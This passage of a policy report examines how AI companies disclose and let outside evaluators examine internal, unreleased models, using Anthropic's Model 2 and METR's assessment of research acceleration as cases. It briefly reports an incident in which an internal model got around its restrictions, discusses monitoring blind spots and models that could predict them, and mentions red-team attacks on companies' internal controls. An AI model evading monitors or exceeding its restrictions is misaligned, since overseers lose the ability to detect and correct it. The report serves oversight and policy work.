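1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
2. How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
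4. What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

The fourth question is especially useful because it asks for a number that readers can compare from one report to the next.

A regulator should ask for both the facts in the ICML list and an argument in the IAPS form. A company could answer the whole ICML list without arguing that its model is safe. A company following the IAPS guide could concentrate on its riskiest model and say little about a released model that does sensitive work, even though the ICML definition of internal deployment includes such models.

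### Who should see what

Delaney and colleagues propose publishing a summary of the risk from misbehaving models and putting the material on insiders in a confidential annex for the regulator. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public an outline and sending the sensitive details to regulators or independent evaluators. The table applies both proposals to each item.

| Item | What it tells the reader | What it could give away | Who should get it |
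|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability compared with public models** | Whether outsiders are judging the company by an outdated model | A coming product; what is worth stealing | Public in outline; regulator for scores |
| **Relation to released models** | Which safety training it probably shares, and where its faults may spread | A new training run, long before launch | Regulator at once; public after a delay |
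| **Share of inference compute used by internal models** | How fast the company is automating its research | Research strategy; a reason for rivals to speed up | Auditor for exact figures; public for a rounded trend |
| **Tasks** | Whether the model can affect training data, tests or its successor | Where in its work the company has found AI useful | Public by category; auditor for details |
| **Human review and time spent working alone** | How far an error could spread before anyone saw it | Little to rivals, though it may embarrass the company | Public for the share reviewed; auditor for each pipeline |
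| **Monitoring** | Whether staff would notice sabotage | A map of blind spots | Public in outline; regulator and auditor for coverage and gaps |
| **Attacks on the company's own safeguards** | Whether the controls work under pressure | Methods that still succeed | Auditor; public after repairs |
| **Alignment tests and observed misbehaviour** | Whether the model has tried to break rules | Test designs that a later model could learn to recognise | Public for incidents; auditor for test materials |
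| **Prohibited uses** | Whether the company has considered dangers such as a model changing its own weights | Very little | Public |
| **Number of people with access** | The scale of insider risk, especially from helpful-only versions | Useful targets, if the list gives roles | Regulator |
| **Vetting and flagged staff** | How easily a spy could get in | What a spy must get past; private facts about employees | Regulator, in the confidential annex |
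| **Full test methods** | Whether the results deserve trust | Dangerous prompts and answers | Auditor |

Several of these items are meaningless without a definition. Delaney and colleagues admit that the share of programming tasks a model can do depends on how a company counts tasks and how much human help it allows. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting inference compute as an average over the month before publication.

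A report on a monitor should give both its detection rate and its false alarm rate. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 sessions contain serious misbehaviour. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad sessions and 1% of the others would produce about 9 genuine alerts and 100 false ones. Readers given only the 90% figure would not know that reviewers must sort through about 11 false alarms for every real problem, and may start to skim.

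The guide recommends that a company explain why it leaves anything out. METR did this when it assessed GPT-5, saying that the model's limited abilities as an agent made some sabotage tests unnecessary. Without an explanation, readers cannot tell whether the company had a good reason to skip a test, forgot to run it, or preferred not to.

### Anthropic's account of Model 2

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, discussed two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2, and disclosed that one was stronger than anything the company had released. According to thezvi, Model 1 is broadly similar to Claude Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely even inside the company. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", but the improvement is smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

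Staff use Model 2 heavily to write code, run agents and generate data. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the data includes AI training data. A model that outsiders cannot examine is therefore helping to shape later models, some of which the public may use.

Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory models it trains but does not intend to release. This does not explain why it would withhold a model its own staff find so useful. thezvi suggests that the model may be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. An overseer needs to know which reason applies, because a model too dangerous for customers needs much tighter internal controls than a specialised one.

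*国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026) describes CoBench, an internal test of 449 real research problems from Anthropic's own work. Staff had already solved the problems, and the model has to find the root cause. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

If the 449 problems are a fair sample of such work, the 12.5-point gap between Model 2 and Mythos 5 has a margin of error of about 6.4 points, so it is probably real. Mythos 5 trails the older Mythos Preview by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance.

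Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which makes the test harder than everyday work. But diagnosing a known problem is easier than deciding which problem is worth studying. For both reasons, Model 2's score of 62.8% does not mean that it can do 62.8% of a researcher's job.

On a second measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by only about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error. The index combines many benchmarks into one number. thezvi equates that lead to roughly a month of progress but suspects this is too low. CoBench deserves more weight in judging internal risk because it resembles the work Model 2 does.

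Anthropic provides much of the information that the two papers' frameworks call for, though not always in a form an overseer can use.

| Subject | What Anthropic disclosed | What an overseer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Comparisons with released models and two sets of scores | The inference budget behind each score; results for hacking |
| **Usage** | Heavy use for code, agents and data; Claude models write most of the code that enters production | Which later models learned from Model 2's data |
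| **Human review** | Claude Opus 4.8 checks code changes; thezvi infers that people no longer do most reviews | The share of training-pipeline changes that an expert reads |
| **Safeguards** | What the monitors look for, how much they sample and where they fall short | Detection rates for Model 2 in particular |
| **Motive** | A long argument that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, with its limitations | The test records behind the main claims |
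| **Governance** | A short review, then limited use in better-controlled parts of the company | The date of first use and the names of those who approved it |

The report does well on the IAPS guide's requirement that a company present the best case against its own conclusions. Anthropic includes a critique written by Claude and a list of ways the company could be wrong, such as its models having stronger covert abilities or recognising tests more often than the company thinks.

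It is weaker on hacking, which it leaves out of its main threat models. thezvi understands the reasoning that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but finds the omission odd. The omission looks odder because Anthropic attributes its higher misalignment risk rating to increased uncertainty after hacking incidents.

The ratings are vague. thezvi doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and notes that Anthropic raised February's rating in its August report. A regulator who relied on the February report was using a rating that Anthropic no longer accepts. Companies should attach a probability range to each rating, or at least name the events that would change it.

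A company also cannot report problems it has not noticed. The Office of Rep. Casar points out in a letter to Anthropic that the company began searching its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If OpenAI had said nothing, the August report might still have called the risk "very low".

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said

OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, according to Charnock and colleagues. This shows that the company's AI helped build its successor, but a regulator would also need to know whether Codex could change the run and who checked its work. OpenAI has separately described how it monitors its internal coding agents for misalignment, how employees can raise concerns, and which teams handle alerts.

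OpenAI has given its fullest accounts of individual internal models after failures, including the Hugging Face break-in and the case of the long-running model that got around its restrictions. These accounts contain details that rarely appear in routine reports, but outsiders get them only when something goes wrong and the company chooses to explain it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes safeguards, which Delaney and colleagues describe as illustrative, for high-stakes internal use where a model might undermine human control. These safeguards show how the company might treat a dangerous model, but a regulator cannot learn from them which models the company's staff are using now or for what purpose.

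Of these disclosures, Anthropic's comes closest to regular reporting on a named internal model, but it also gives critics more to object to. thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but now credits the company for revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose. Regulators should not assume that a developer has the most problems because it reports the most.

### When the report should arrive

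Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in internal use on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. Different reporting rules would have produced very different warnings:

| Rule | Date due for Mythos Preview | Timing relative to the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before staff use begins | 24 February | 42 days before |
| Full report within 14 days of first use | 10 March | 28 days before |
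| Report at the end of the calendar quarter | 31 March | 7 days before |
| Anthropic's own risk update on the model | 7 April | Same day |
| Quarterly report that just missed the model's first day | About 25 May | About 48 days after |

A company also needs time to write a report. Anthropic's August report covers events up to 15 July, 30 days before publication. With the same delay, a report due on 31 March would have covered only the first few days of Mythos Preview's use.

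Suppose that a company uses a model internally for *L* days before announcing it, and publishes a report every *T* days that covers events until *d* days before publication. If the model is equally likely to enter use at any point in the reporting cycle, the chance that a scheduled report reveals it before its announcement is (*L* − *d*)/*T*, as long as *L* is at least *d* and the result is no more than one. For a 42-day internal phase and quarterly reports, the chance is 42/90, or 47%, if the reports are completely up to date, and 12/90, or 13%, if they have a 30-day delay. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and at six months, with the same delay, the chance is about 7%.

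A report triggered by a new model avoids this problem, but someone has to decide what counts as a trigger. Under the IAPS guide, a company first asks whether the system poses more risk than anything it has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or comes from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. It then asks whether the change undermines its safety case. If so, it has 14 days to submit a new report, or a shorter update if only part of the case has failed. A serious and unexpected incident should also prompt a new safety case.

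The first step's three examples leave out wider access, although the guide elsewhere treats access as a major source of risk. A company might therefore conclude that it needs no new report when it lets a model it already sells start training runs. Charnock and colleagues offer a useful remedy, which is for the company to report any new use of a model on sensitive tasks, even if it thinks the old safety case covers that use.

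Both papers keep a quarterly report as a backstop, since a company may overlook a trigger and many small changes can add up. Fixed dates are also easier to enforce, because a regulator can see that a company missed a deadline but cannot know that it failed to report a model the regulator has never heard of.

The best arrangement would combine a short notice, a full report and a quarterly list. Before staff use begins, the company would send the regulator a one-page notice giving the model's name, permissions and safeguards, who approved it and the date. The company should already have this information, because it needed it to approve the model. The full report would follow within 14 days. Every three months the company would list all its internal models with their dates of first use, so that an auditor could check for any that should have been reported but were not.

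### Disclosing how AI helps build new models

On 26 October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The framework would let the US government see more of this work while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

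The proposal addresses an important gap, because AI research is the internal use most likely to make the next model stronger than outsiders expect. How much they would learn depends on the measures companies had to report. The IAPS guide suggests several:

- the share of programming tasks in the company's own code that a model can complete;
- the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance;
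- the compute spent on experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed;
- spending on inference for research, compared with researchers' salaries;
- the results of matched tasks given to people, to AI and to mixed teams;
- surveys of how much faster staff think they work.

No single measure is enough. Because inference keeps getting cheaper, a regulator should ask for tokens as well as dollars.

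Speed-up figures are also easy to misread. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the company's overall pace of progress as a warning sign. In August the company judged that AI had not caused such a doubling, though SiliconANGLE reports that it was less confident than before. The two claims are compatible. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, making the other half four times faster reduces the total time to 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 0.625 of what it was, which is an overall speed-up of only 1.6 times.

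Surveys need particular care. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative response in its February report. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low if it had only the report's evidence. It was reassured by evidence that emerged after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, and it recommended larger surveys, more detailed answer options and other measures that would give earlier warning. A regulator should ask for the survey questions and anonymous answers as well as the average.

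### Trade secrets, security and routine

Companies can reasonably object that reports would help their rivals. Disclosing that an internal model comes from a new training run may reveal a product months early, and disclosing a sudden shift of compute towards AI research could prompt competitors to hurry. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can delay publication, round the figures or send them only to regulators and auditors.

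Such exceptions need limits, or a company could label anything embarrassing a trade secret. In its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it removed text that would increase the risk of misuse, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. It asked internal and external reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a good practice for every company, provided some of the reviewers do not work for it and can publish their disagreement.

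Security is a stronger objection. A dishonest employee could use a detailed account of monitoring to find out what goes unwatched. A model might be able to do the same, and Delaney and colleagues advise companies to consider this risk when deciding what to redact. In its August report, Anthropic gives sampling rates for several kinds of internal activity and concedes that a sufficiently aware AI could predict some of the gaps. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring, they did not name the ones it was worried about. This is only mildly reassuring, because later models may learn from the published report.

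The public does not need exact sampling rates, so a company could publish the approximate share of agent activity it monitors and tell the regulator what it does not monitor and when it will close those gaps. It should also monitor a small random sample of all activity, as thezvi recommends, so that no employee or model can be sure of going unwatched. The confidential report to the regulator will attract spies, so an agency without secure systems should read it on the company's premises.

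Routine reports can become useless even if every statement in them is true. A company that files every three months may copy most of its last report, and an official who receives hundreds of pages may stop reading closely. Delaney and colleagues would let a report's length depend on how much the risk has changed, so a quiet quarter might need only updated figures and a statement that the old safety case still holds. Listing all changes since the last report on the first page would also help.

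Charnock and colleagues warn that companies given a list of disclosures may publish nothing beyond it, and that pressure to publish could discourage them from investigating their own practices. For example, a company can avoid reporting bad results about its monitoring by never testing it. The best defence is to require companies to list the tests they did not run and explain why, and to penalise late or dishonest reports more heavily than bad results.

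Companies this large should be able to manage the cost of reporting. Charnock and colleagues expect most of that cost to come at the start, when a company compiles an inventory of its internal models, though they did not measure it. Compiling the inventory would be valuable in itself because it would show whether the company knows which models it is running.

The ICML paper also says that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can be used against them later. That seems too optimistic. A company that wants to keep using a model has a reason to understate its dangers, and one seeking investors has a reason to exaggerate its abilities. 吕 reads Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2, made shortly before its planned share sale, partly as a signal to the market that the company still leads the field. A regulator cannot rule out either kind of distortion by asking for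 a longer report, because the company would write that report too.

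## Giving outside evaluators access

An outside evaluator can check what a company writes about its own models only as far as the company gives it access. METR examined Anthropic in three ways in the second half of 2026. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before release, reviewed one part of the August Risk Report using only the text, and spent eleven weeks inside the company studying how much AI speeds up research there. The most important finding came from the eleven-week study, and it is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

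### What each kind of access can establish

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after comments from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions.

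A careful evaluator can find gaps in a company's argument just by reading its report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report in May, it objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR later studied that question from inside the company. It also published two versions of the May review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and told readers to rely on the first. Every evaluator should do the same, because otherwise a company can fix a weak report before publication and leave no sign that anyone objected.

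But a reader cannot tell whether the stated facts are true or what the company left out. METR said the practices it used in its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

**Testing through an interface.** If Opus 5.5 completes a dangerous task in METR's tests, it has that ability, whatever the company believed. A failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, for the reasons given earlier. In ten business days, evaluators can fit only about four 60-hour runs back to back. They also can't learn through an interface which company systems a model can reach or whether anyone reads the alerts it sets off.

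In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it described a similar exercise it ran at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to the news site Bot Mutiny.

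Evaluators who work inside the company can compare its claims with its records and question the people who produced them. They can also learn which models exist, which testing through an interface would not reveal.

| | Reading the report | Testing through an interface | Attacking the controls | Working inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can establish** | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated evidence | That a model can do a task | That a safeguard fails | Whether records and staff support the company's claims |
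| **Cannot establish** | Whether the evidence is true or complete | That a model would fail with a larger budget; how staff use it | That the other safeguards work | What is in records the company withholds; abilities that nobody has tested |

More of one kind of access does not make up for the lack of another. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR never tried Anthropic's unreleased models during its eleven weeks inside the company, and had not asked to. It therefore saw less of those models than it had seen of Opus 5.5 through an interface.

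### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of how staff use AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator mentioned earlier as thezvi, quotes METR's fuller list of the data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and forecasts of how a future model would score. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place Anthropic's unreleased models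 on the same timeline as the released ones.

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score on which Model 2 narrowly led Mythos 5. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

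The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is spread across the test tasks, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation.

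Little of this caution reached the public. The news agency AP (2026) opened its story by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That opening left out that the figure applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers. METR does not know how far the gains carry over to messier work.

METR had to separate AI's contribution to the acceleration from the effects of other changes at the company. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If progress has doubled from one unit a year to two, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit. The pace without AI's help would be 1.2 units a year, so AI multiplies it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

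The interviews show why METR could not be more exact. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described early signs that it soon might.

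*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another finding, that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding may matter more to a regulator than the estimate of current speed, but it is much harder to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Inside access changed informed opinion. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been publicly saying much the same thing. But confirmation from someone who has seen the records is stronger evidence than another statement from the company.

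### The August report and the early-warning threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026) summarises the July version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI doing the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

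The public version of the August Risk Report stated that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, it put the central estimate just below two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

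METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the inside assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but disagreed about the threshold, which it said those models had plausibly already crossed. Both sides had nearly the same number. The public report stated plainly that the company was below the threshold, although the underlying estimate was uncertain and on the edge of it. Nobody without the private version could have known this. An overseer should therefore ask for both versions and compare their conclusions line by line.

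In the first week of November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, in an amended filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. If METR is right about July, at least 118 days had passed by then.

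Two ambiguities in the threshold kept this dispute alive:

- **How much of the doubling must come from AI.** By the calculation above, AI alone multiplies progress by about 1.7, which is short of two. If it is enough that the total has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, METR's estimate meets the test.
- **Which earlier period to compare with.** METR measured against the average from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which may have been slow for Anthropic. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that was 20% above the average, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6.

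The word "expect" let Anthropic declare the threshold met without resolving either point. The wording suits an early-warning rule, because a company that waits for proof will get its warning late. But it also makes the timing depend on the company's own forecast, which outsiders cannot see.

### Who may redact, and what the evaluator may say

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. A table in the assessment lists the kinds of evidence METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

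METR said that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

This defence has some merit, since anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast should hesitate before publishing methods that would speed it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive influenced the decision to redact.

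Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. METR's own description is more guarded. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. An evaluator could help readers by stating whether each redacted item raised or lowered the estimate.

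Other METR work on internal models has lost far less to redaction. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject matter. An evaluator can describe how a company's agents misbehave without helping its competitors much, but measurements of the company's research progress are among the most valuable things it owns. Rules on redaction will therefore matter most for automated research, which is also what outsiders already know least about.

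On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now has access like an employee's and will publish its own risk assessments. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

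| | October review of the Risk Report | November inside assessment | Terms announced on 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can Anthropic block publication?** | Yes | METR mentions only a right to redact | No |
| **What can it redact?** | Any part | Any non-public information | Narrow categories set in advance |
| **What may METR say about redactions?** | It stated that there were none | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | Also whether it thinks they were justified |

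The November assessment began two months before the new terms and kept the older, wider right to redact. METR's right to disclose that a company has redacted something, and whether a finding depends on the redacted material, comes from its general statement of approach, dated 14 October. Anthropic's terms go further by letting METR say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal the content. Any rule should include at least this right, because a company has a reason to redact less when an evaluator can criticise its redactions.

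It is less clear that the new terms would have preserved the missing evidence. The examples of permitted redactions are customer data, material covered by legal privilege, and information about the design of Anthropic's models. A forecast of next year's progress is none of these, although a company could interpret "design" broadly enough to include much of its research. In the same announcement, Anthropic describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive and unsuitable for publication. The first assessment that METR completes under these terms should show how they work in practice.

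A legislature could further reduce the company's discretion by requiring a numbered list of all redactions with the reason for each, an expiry date after which the company must publish the redacted text or justify the redaction again, and an unredacted copy for the regulator. Mowshowitz endorses a blunter proposal from the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the material from Anthropic.

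### Dependence on the company

METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. It can afford to refuse fees because it has donors. In August, METR announced that they had committed about $71 million over the previous six months.

Evaluators can depend on AI companies for jobs and access as well as money, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism even when they are unpaid. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR disclosed all this itself. It also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, as Bot Mutiny reports.

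In September, SE Gyges, who writes an AI newsletter, argued against relying on METR, soon after Anthropic's chief executive had promised such evaluators continuing access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

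Some of this criticism looks weaker after November. METR published a conclusion that Anthropic had not reached in August, on a subject that mattered to Anthropic's share sale. A captured evaluator could easily have called 1.97 "less than two". But Gyges is right about authority. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, and could only disclose that the check had been planned.

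Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator whose laptops, office and data all come from the company falls short of the last part, however honest its staff. Several measures would help:

- A regulator or an independent fund pays the evaluator and chooses which one examines which company.
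- Evaluators may not take a job at a company they have assessed for a year or two, and must disclose any approach.
- The scope of the work is public at the start, and the evaluator publishes every request that the company refuses.
- The company cannot end the access early without giving the regulator its reasons in writing.

The first of these matters most, because a company that can choose its evaluator can avoid one with a reputation for being difficult. Few people can do this work, and many of them will want to work at a frontier developer at some point. A long waiting period before evaluators can take such jobs would lead some of them to join a developer right away instead of becoming evaluators.

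### Protecting secrets

A company that shares its records with an outside evaluator also has to trust the evaluator's security. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public information to material only a small internal group may see. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, its abilities, and which company built it, and they discuss it only by codename.

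Attackers target even careful evaluators. In March 2026 thieves stole a key to METR's account for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to read internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

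Keeping a developer's research data on the company's machines is safer than giving copies to several evaluators, because a spy would then need to breach only the least secure evaluator. Anthropic's October terms appear to keep the data on company machines by issuing laptops. But the company may be able to see which files the evaluators open and so learn what they suspect. The contract should forbid the company from looking at records of file access except to investigate a leak, and the evaluators should keep their draft conclusions on their own systems.

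### A private evaluator, a licensed auditor or a government institute

The White House accord calls for companies to use outside auditors or evaluators, and Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028. Neither specifies which kind of organisation is best suited to examining an unreleased model.

| | Private evaluator | Licensed auditor | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Why the company opens its doors** | It chooses to | The law requires it | It chooses to at present; a law could require it |
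| **Main strength** | Specialist staff who can follow an unexpected lead | The company cannot end the audit because it dislikes the result | Can handle state secrets and alert officials who have the power to act |
| **Main weakness** | The company controls the terms | Needs an agreed standard to audit against | Has to compete with industry salaries; may publish little |
| **Who pays** | Donors, or companies through fees and free tokens | Usually the company | Taxpayers |

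The lack of agreed endpoints, described earlier, is a serious obstacle to licensed audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature. Companies do not make structured, standard claims about loss of control over AI that someone could prove true or false, and training may just have taught models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that researchers can debate it and work out what a good standard would be.

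Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access needs to come with expertise and tests that others can repeat. Nobody can repeat METR's November analysis from what Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

Cotra's argument is weaker for questions with definite answers. An auditor needs no new science to check whether every account that can reach the training computers is monitored, whether a staff survey counted missing answers as negative, or whether the public and private versions of a risk report agree. Licensed auditors could start with these checks. Finding out how fast AI is accelerating research, or whether a model is hiding its aims, requires open-ended investigation like METR's.

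Such questions need more than one evaluator's opinion. If the evidence has to stay secret, two or three organisations should see the same unredacted file and each estimate the answer before discussing it with the others. The public could at least learn whether independent experts agreed. Anthropic has begun to widen its group of evaluators. The group now includes the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. But evaluators who study different subjects cannot check one another's work, so some of their work should overlap.

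### What governments can see before release

The US and British governments each have an institute that tests frontier models, and both depend mainly on the companies' cooperation. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after public release.

Britain's AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards, but only during the four days mentioned earlier. An institute can learn a lot about a model's hacking ability in that time, but it would find out almost nothing about how OpenAI's staff had used the model in the previous weeks.

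Like the White House's voluntary framework, an agreement tied to release dates gives officials no access to a model that has no release date. Anthropic's Model 2 could work on its successors for years without ever being due for a test. To close this gap, the institutes' access would have to begin when a company first uses a model internally, and include permissions and monitoring records as well as the model itself.

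Governments and private evaluators also draw on the same few experts. METR is a partner of AISI, belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. These ties spread knowledge that would otherwise stay in the companies, but an official who wants a second opinion on METR's work may end up asking one of METR's partners.

### Unreleased models and large inference budgets

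METR's November result depended on scores from models the public has never used. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change in pace. Adding the internal models makes that argument much harder to defend. It also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Claude Haiku system card, to about 1.9, so an evaluator without those scores would have underestimated the trend.

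However, those scores came from Anthropic's own tests. METR could examine the results and question the people who ran the tests, but it could not find out what the same model would do with better tools or a hundred times the budget. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute on their own models as ordinary users get. His figure is a social media remark, not a measurement, but even a much smaller gap would mean that an evaluator with an ordinary account could test far less than the company can.

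A rule should therefore give evaluators the strongest model that staff are using, with the fewest safeguards that anyone at the company has, and an inference budget at least equal to the most the company spends on one task. Evaluators would not need a budget that large for every test. Ten attempts at the price of the HAWK attack would cost about $1 million, which is little for a large frontier developer.

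The developer has to supply this budget. METR's $71 million would pay for 710 such attempts if it spent nothing on staff, but no evaluator can buy time on a model that is not for sale. Evaluators therefore cannot do the work without free tokens, and a company could punish an unwelcome finding by cutting them off. The rule should fix the allowance before testing starts and let the evaluator decide how to use it.

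## Deciding who may use a model that is held back from release

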